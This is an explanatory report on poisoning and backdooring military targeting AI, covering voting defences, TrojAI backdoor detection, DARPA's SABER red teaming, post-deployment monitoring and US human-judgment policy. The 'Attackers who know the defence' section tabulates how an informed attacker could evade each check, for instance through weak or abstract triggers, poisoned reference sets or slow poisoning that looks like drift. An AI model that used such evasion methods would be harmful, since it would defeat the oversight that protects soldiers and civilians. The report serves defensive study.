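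Each training image belongs to only one part, so a poisoned image can corrupt only one model. Suppose that 38 of 50 models label a vehicle "launcher" and 12 label it "fuel truck". In the worst case, each poisoned image switches one vote from "launcher" to "fuel truck" and so reduces the lead of 26 by two. With 12 poisoned images, the result would be 26 to 24 and "launcher" would still win. With 13, it could be a tie. More generally, if n₁ models vote for the winning label and n₂ for the runner-up, r poisoned images can't change the answer as long as

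2r < n₁ − n₂

The guarantee is only that this many poisoned images can't change the outcome. This holds for any kind of poisoned image, even if the attacker knows the method and has seen all the data. The answer can still be wrong, because 38 models can be wrong without any poisoning.

The proof depends on keeping the models separate. The rule that assigns each image to a part of the training data must use only that image's content, such as a hash of it, because otherwise adding one image could move many others to different parts. The random choices made in training also have to be fixed in advance. Most importantly for military use, the models can't all start from the same untrusted pretrained detector, because a backdoor in it could affect every vote.

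This method greatly reduces accuracy because each of the 50 models learns from only 2 percent of the data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's 50 models together labelled about 70 percent of pictures correctly, while ordinary networks of the time exceeded 90 percent. For half of the test pictures, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that nine poisoned images among the 50,000 used for training would not change the answer.

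Military datasets make this problem worse. Dividing TNO's 1,456 images among 50 models would give each model about 29. A collection of 100,000 images would give each model 2,000, but an attacker who spread 250 poisoned images evenly would put five into each model's share. The guarantee would then no longer apply, though the attack might still fail. Running 50 models also takes about 50 times as much computing, which is a heavy burden for a drone.

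### TrojAI's search for hidden backdoors

An army that buys or downloads a finished model may never see its training data. In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, therefore began a programme called TrojAI to look for ways to find a backdoor by examining the model itself. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), covers image models, language models, and systems for cybersecurity and other tasks.

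The organisers trained collections of clean and backdoored models. Competing teams submitted detection programs, which the organisers ran on models the teams had not seen, including some with unfamiliar types of trigger. Two main methods emerged.

Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights. It is fast because it doesn't run the model on any input. Reese and colleagues found that it worked best on small models when there was also a set of similar models for comparison. In large, complex models, the changes a backdoor makes are too small a part of the whole to stand out.

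Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, a simple version asks for each label t:

choose m and p to minimise Σ L(f(T(x); w), t) + λ · |m|

As before, T(x) pastes the pattern p onto the part of the image selected by the mask m. The size of the mask is |m|, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large one. A pattern normally has to cover much of an image to make the model label every vehicle a "fuel truck". If a few pixels are enough, the search may have found a backdoor. This method was arguably the most successful in the competition, especially on larger models, but it requires much more computing.

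Some teams looked for backdoors without a set of comparison models. One successful method was to train several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and then compare them with it. The differences were larger when the suspect model had a backdoor, presumably because the students copied its ordinary behaviour but not its response to a trigger that was absent from their training.

The detectors often overfitted to the models their developers had tuned them on. Reese and colleagues report that results were very sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained and how large its training steps were. Methods for images also needed substantial work before they could handle text. An army can't assume that a detector with a high competition score will work on a new targeting model from a different supplier.

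The programme also tested whether detectors could find weak backdoors, which work only some of the time. Such a backdoor might be enough for an enemy whose vehicles pass many cameras. In models that answer questions about a text, weak backdoors were almost as easy to find as strong ones, with the typical detector's area under the ROC curve falling by less than 0.05. Results were much worse for a later group of language models. Four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.0 on models with strong backdoors had widely varying scores on models with weaker ones, and the worst did little better than guessing. That test used only 12 weakly backdoored models, so the exact scores mean little, but it shows that a detector with a perfect score on one kind of backdoor may not do as well on another.

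A clean model can also behave as if someone had planted a backdoor. For example, a model that has nearly always seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural Trojans" and found that they often caused false alarms. An enemy can exploit a natural Trojan just as it would a planted one, so the owner has reason to repair either. But finding such a shortcut does not show that anybody tampered with the model.

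Repairing a backdoored model is difficult too. Selective Amnesia, one of TrojAI's more promising methods, trains the model on deliberately wrong labels until it forgets much of what it learned, then retrains it on clean data. This and other methods reduced the effect of triggers while preserving much of the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because the owner can't be certain that none of the backdoor remains. Training a new model from scratch is safer if the army has a trustworthy dataset, but it may take too long in a war.

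The largest gap is in checking language models. TrojAI did little work on models with more than seven billion weights or on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a security crisis, because a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. A program cannot try every possible text. Armies are adding language models to their decision-support systems before anyone has a reliable way to check them for backdoors.

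### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers can also read published defences. An attacker who expects the defender to use AutoDetect can train a similar autoencoder on MS COCO, which is public, and look for a trigger that the autoencoder reconstructs well. The attacker would still have to guess how much reconstruction error the defender tolerates, because that depends on a clean sample of the defender's own images. The table shows how an informed attacker might respond to each kind of check and the basis for each judgment.

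| Check | Possible response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Poison the data before the owner signs it, or steal the signing key | Follows from how they work |
| AutoDetect | Use a small patch, or ordinary objects as the trigger | TNO's tests for small patches; inference for objects |
| Screens with a clean reference set | Get poisoned images into the reference set | Tests on five defences |
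| Searches for backdoors in finished models | Use a weak backdoor or an abstract trigger | TrojAI's tests for weak backdoors; its researchers' judgment for abstract ones |
| Voting by separate models | Add more poisoned images than the guarantee covers, or corrupt a shared pretrained model | Follows from the proof |

Monitoring a model after training has a similar weakness. NSA advises that abrupt changes in performance suggest an attack, while gradual changes more likely reflect drift, which happens as the world changes and the model's training data becomes outdated. An attacker who knows this can poison the data slowly, as Conti recommends in his proposal for poisoning rivals' models. A backdoor needn't change performance at all until someone uses the trigger.

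There may be no complete defence against an attacker who trains the model. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if certain standard cryptographic methods are secure, such an attacker could plant a backdoor that no practical test of the model's outputs would find. For some simple types of model, even a full examination of the weights would not reveal it. Testing the finished model therefore can't fully protect an army from a hostile supplier. The proof doesn't show how often anyone plants such backdoors, and it doesn't cover an outsider who can only add a few images to a dataset. Reese and colleagues leave defences against these cryptographic backdoors to future research.

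Combining checks still makes an attack harder. An attacker would have to find a trigger that passes the image screen, survives training, escapes the search for backdoors and works outdoors. Changing a trigger to get past one check may weaken it elsewhere. For example, a patch small enough to escape AutoDetect would be hard for a drone's camera to see from a distance.

### SABER's field exercises

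*SABER*, a programme page from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, states that the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Researchers have shown that attacks work in simulations and controlled settings, but they have not shown this in military operations. The SABER programme, announced in 2025, aims to fill this gap with a red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would to find its weaknesses.

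DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a planned 24-month programme of repeated exercises on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says the team would plan for four months, then run four exercises on ground vehicles over nine months. It would then repeat the process with drones and use the last stage to write up its methods.

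Bastian argues that earlier work has concentrated too much on the model. His red team can also attack the sensors, the data links and the vehicle's surroundings. DARPA particularly wants to know how an enemy could combine attacks. For example, a patch that fails when a drone has a clear picture might work if jamming has reduced the picture's quality, which laboratory tests of patches alone would not reveal.

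BAE Systems, a defence company, received a $3.9 million SABER contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA does not appear to have published results from any exercise. Some results may remain secret, since a report on how to defeat a military drone would help an enemy.

If results do appear, readers will need to know how much the attackers were told. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a set of DARPA's answers to prospective contractors, says that the red team will receive details of the vehicles when the programme starts and as it plans the exercises. A real enemy might have to steal that information, so an attack that succeeds in the exercises might be harder to carry out in war. It would be reassuring if an attack failed even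 with such help.

The exercises will also leave systems such as Maven largely untested. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry's red teams were concentrating on language models and other generative AI, while SABER deals with older kinds of machine learning in battlefield vehicles. A decision-support system that combines image detectors, language models and human analysts would need its own exercises. Its owners would have to repeat them as the models change, because findings about one version may not apply to the next.

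## Operating when a system may be compromised

Some corrupted targeting models will pass every check and enter service. Hershkovitz concludes that no single layer of defence reliably prevents poisoning, and advises those responsible for military AI to assume that some poisoned data will get through. They then need ways to notice false outputs, limit the harm and keep working without the model.

No army is publicly known to have found a corrupted targeting model in service and recovered from it. The evidence on how well forces are prepared comes from policy documents, government auditors and press accounts of exercises.

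### Confirmation from an independent source

The best protection against a false output is a second source that doesn't share a sensor, training data or model with the first. A soldier who can see a launcher the system has reported through binoculars is such a source. A second photograph run through the same model is not, and another company's model may not be either, because it may have learned from the same public images.

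An example with invented rates shows why shared training data matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an enemy has poisoned a given set of training images. A detector trained on poisoned images misses 90 percent of launchers that carry the enemy's mark, and one trained on clean images misses 5 percent. Apart from the effect of poisoning, the detectors' errors are independent.

| What the army uses | Calculation | Chance of missing a marked launcher |
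|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 | 13.5% |
| Two detectors trained on the same data | 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.05² | 8.3% |
| Two detectors trained on separate data | 0.135² | 1.8% |
| One detector, and a patrol that misses one launcher in five | 0.135 × 0.2 | 2.7% |

A second detector trained on the same data mostly catches the first one's ordinary mistakes. If the data is poisoned, both detectors still miss the launcher 81 percent of the time. The patrol is much less reliable than a clean detector, but it prevents four-fifths of the misses because the mark has no effect on it. Separate data gives the best result in the table only because the example assumes the enemy's chances of poisoning each set are unrelated, but an enemy able to poison one public collection may well have poisoned the other.

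Written reports can also share a hidden origin. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical training exercise that includes a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose an urgent response. The exercise label gets lost, so an officer sees three consistent reports of something that never happened. Software can guard against this by keeping a record of the original observation with every report and counting observations instead of reports.

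Human analysts aren't necessarily independent of the model either. Hershkovitz points out that people and AI systems now draw on many of the same sources, including Wikipedia and scientific papers. An analyst who looks up a model's claim may find the same planted sentence the model learned it from.

Confirming a target takes satellite time, aircraft or patrols, so an army will usually confirm only the targets it is about to strike. These checks don't reveal launchers the model has missed, so someone also has to check places where it detected nothing.

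### Monitoring a model in use

Engineers can regularly test a model in use on images whose contents they know. If it stops finding launchers that it found last week, someone may have altered its weights. The tests take so little computing that engineers can run them every hour. They have to keep the images secret and change them often, because an intruder who had them could train an altered model to pass.

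Comparing the model's reports with what people find on the ground is slower but tests the model under real conditions. Suppose the model has reported 1,000 sites as empty, and ten of them hide marked launchers. If soldiers visit 30 sites at random, they have about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one launcher. They would have to visit about 260 for a 95 percent chance. Few armies could spare the patrols, so ground observation is more useful when there is already reason to suspect tampering.

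Analysts can also watch for changes in the pattern of errors. A rise in misses that affects only one valley, camera or type of vehicle is more suspicious than a small rise everywhere. But a single strange error proves little, because untampered models make strange errors too.

A dormant backdoor can pass all of these tests. The engineers' images don't contain the trigger, ground observers find the model's reports as accurate as usual, and the pattern of errors stays the same. Once the enemy starts using the trigger, ground observation and error patterns may expose the backdoor. Monitoring can then shorten the attack, though the first launchers will probably go undetected.

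It is unclear how widely the Pentagon monitors AI systems in use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment. Officials from six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. The sample was small and included early-stage projects, so the survey doesn't show how many fielded systems go unmonitored.

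### Responding to suspected tampering

An army that suspects tampering with a model can isolate it, go back to an earlier version, work without the model, trace the source of the fault and train a replacement. The table is inferred from how these systems work.

| Step | Main cost | When it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the model | Its output, perhaps because of a false alarm | False records have already reached other databases |
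| Return to an earlier version | Recognition of the newest vehicles and decoys | The older version has the same fault |
| Work without the model | More staff, or fewer targets | Staff still rely on records that the model created |
| Trace the source | Days or weeks of engineers' time | Nobody kept records before the attack |
| Retrain | Clean data, computing time and new tests | The source of the poison is still in the data |

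Isolation has to be quick to be useful, but if a force isolates its models too readily, an enemy can disable them by causing a few conspicuous errors. A partial restriction would reduce this danger. The software could keep showing the model's detections, with a warning, but stop turning them into target records until a person confirmed them from another source.

Restoring an earlier version works well against a tampered update or recently altered weights, provided the army kept a clean copy out of the attacker's reach. It may not help against poisoned training data. If the backdoor came from a public detector that the army used to build all its models, every earlier version could contain it.

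Working without the model takes far more time. At African Lion 2026, an exercise in Morocco, an American officer told CBS News (2026) that a targeting decision had taken three minutes with Palantir's software and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. His estimate comes from one drill, not a controlled comparison. If he is right, a staff that loses the software could need 40 to 60 times as long for each decision.

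The difference matters most in a large war. In Dagens' *US Army says it is "drowning in data", forcing shift to AI*, Colonel Jeff Pickler, who commands an Army task force in Europe, expects to have to process 1,500 targets a day there, which he calls "beyond the human scope". If one person spent two hours on each target, the work would take 3,000 hours a day, or 375 people on eight-hour shifts. The 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people for targeting in its exercises. An army that had cut its targeting staff to that size would have to strike far fewer targets until it had a clean model.

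Checking the software's targets takes much less work than finding them by hand. If each check took ten minutes, about 31 people could check all 1,500 targets in eight hours. Pickler's figure therefore supports using AI to find targets more than it supports leaving the AI's results unchecked.

Investigators need provenance records to trace a fault. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires software teams using AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction covers AI that helps write software, so it doesn't guarantee such records for targeting models.

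Retraining can also require official approval. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon when its algorithms or the countermeasures it is likely to face have changed substantially. A poisoning attack could cause both changes. The review guards against a hasty repair that introduces a new fault, but keeps the weapon out of use for longer.

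An army that finds the trigger can train a separate detector to look for the mark, which would reveal the vehicles the mark was meant to hide. The enemy would stop using the mark once it learned of this, so the army has a reason to keep the discovery secret.

### What exercises have practised

The closest public example of isolating a suspect system comes from recent tests of Next Generation Command and Control, the US Army's new battlefield software, which combines more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. An Army officer told Axios that monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026).

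The quarantine probably wouldn't stop a poisoned targeting model. Quarantine tools usually look for software that opens unexpected connections or files, and a model with a backdoor does neither. It runs normally but gives a wrong answer.

Some soldiers also had to work without parts of the same software when connection problems cut them off at Project Convergence, the Army's 2026 technology exercise in California. Others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. The maps would have been useful after an attack, but soldiers who know the tablets well may stop keeping them. Delaporte (2026) argues in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* that forces should deliberately train to operate without AI.

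Other exercises have focused on different threats. In April 2026, the Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise about an AI-driven cyberattack on Army networks that moved faster than human defenders could respond, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The exercise tested how to keep an intruder out, and the published account includes no mention of a corrupted targeting model.

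Eurasia Review recommends fault-injection trials, in which organisers introduce an error to see whether the safeguards stop it. It cites the false NORAD warning of 1979, which built-in checks exposed in less than six minutes. In a similar trial for a targeting staff, organisers could replace the staff's model with a corrupted one partway through an exercise, then measure how long the staff took to notice, how many false targets it approved and how many real ones it could process without the model. No such trial has been reported publicly, although forces may have run one in secret.

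### Does human approval still protect anyone?

Defenders of current practice treat the person who approves a strike as the last safeguard. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop" for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reprinted by NDTV). This safeguard helps protect against tampering because a backdoor in the model can't approve a strike.

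Critics reply that the approval can mean little at high speed and volume. According to Oliverio, Anna Mysyshyn questioned at the September 2026 congressional hearing whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that faster targeting makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment.

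In US Air Force experiments in 2025, AI systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour, an average of more than 300 per problem, according to Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*. The software also ranked the solutions, so a commander would need to read only the first few. But an enemy that could influence the ranking would then control which options the commander considered.

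The critics' argument is strongest where the reviewer sees only what the software provides. A reviewer can stop a false target only with enough time to examine it, evidence that doesn't come from the same model, and the authority to refuse the strike. Before the Belgrade embassy bombing, one officer had doubts but couldn't get the building off the target list. Reviewers also need to know that nobody will penalise them for a mistaken refusal, because otherwise they have a reason to approve doubtful targets.

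Counting refusals won't show whether reviewers are doing their job, because they might approve every target either because the model is excellent or because they aren't checking. The Army's goal of 90 to 95 percent agreement between AI and human assessments, which Dagens reports, has the same weakness. Agreement could rise because the model has improved or because reviewers have begun to copy it, as the experiments on automation bias suggest they might. Telling the difference would require some analysts to judge the images before seeing the model's answer.

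An army could measure how often reviewers catch false targets by planting known ones in an exercise. If reviewers caught 45 out of 50, their true catch rate would probably be between 78 and 97 percent. That range is wide, but it would be better evidence than either side of the dispute has published.

### US policy on human judgment

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last reissued in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The 2012 version already listed enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the possible causes of weapon failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

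Allied policies are similarly general. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's commitment to "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies how much time or evidence a reviewer needs.

The directive also treats weapons differently depending on who selects the target, a distinction that Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discusses. If a person selects it, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and generally avoids the senior review required for fully autonomous weapons. A system could therefore stay under the lighter rules even if that person clicks without checking anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. That change still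 wouldn't cover a system such as Maven as long as people formally approve its targets.

These rules are under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would manage the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. The deadline fell in early September, but Oliverio's report on the hearing later that month still cited the 2023 directive.

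The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to Bloomberg, whose reporters read the document, the doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current systems but expects future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the report. The official assurance about a human in the loop therefore describes present practice, which the doctrine leaves room to change.

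Congress may set a firmer rule. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't explain what such judgment would involve. The bill would, however, require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. Incident reports could help reveal tampering, since an error in one unit may look ordinary until someone compares it with an error in another.

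### Staff for testing and civilian protection

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the armed services' tests of their own weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that he said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) adds that he expected to save $300 million a year.

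The office has since regained some of its posts. The totals below are added up from figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |

The cyber team, probably the most relevant to tampering, is almost back to its former size. The office as a whole has about half its earlier civilian posts, and the number of weapon programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Its staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons with undocumented faults reaching troops.

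Former officials disagreed about how much the cuts to the Pentagon's testing-oversight office would matter. Some told Defense One, in *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety, because the services still run their own tests. Others feared the loss of independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. There is no public evidence that the larger office would have caught a poisoned model. But the office can question a service's tests without a stake in the weapon's success, and it now has fewer people to do so.

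The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps project teams follow the department's AI guidelines, is also short of staff. KJZZ reports that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage but had not acted on it by 22 October.

The number of civilian-protection staff has also fallen, according to the officials who described the inquiry into the Minab school strike. The revised targeting doctrine contains new material on reducing civilian harm, which a Joint Staff spokesperson called a key update. Staff still have to apply it to each target, and a smaller staff has less time to notice that a site listed in the database as a barracks has a playground.

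Hegseth argued in a January 2026 speech that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Faster approval could help an army recover from tampering, because a clean replacement would reach its units sooner, but the value of that speed depends on which checks the army drops. In September he ordered the services to reuse one another's test results for counter-drone systems and not to repeat a safety review unless a material change created new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This avoids wasted work when the first test was sound, but if that test missed a backdoor, every service that relied on the result would accept the same fault.
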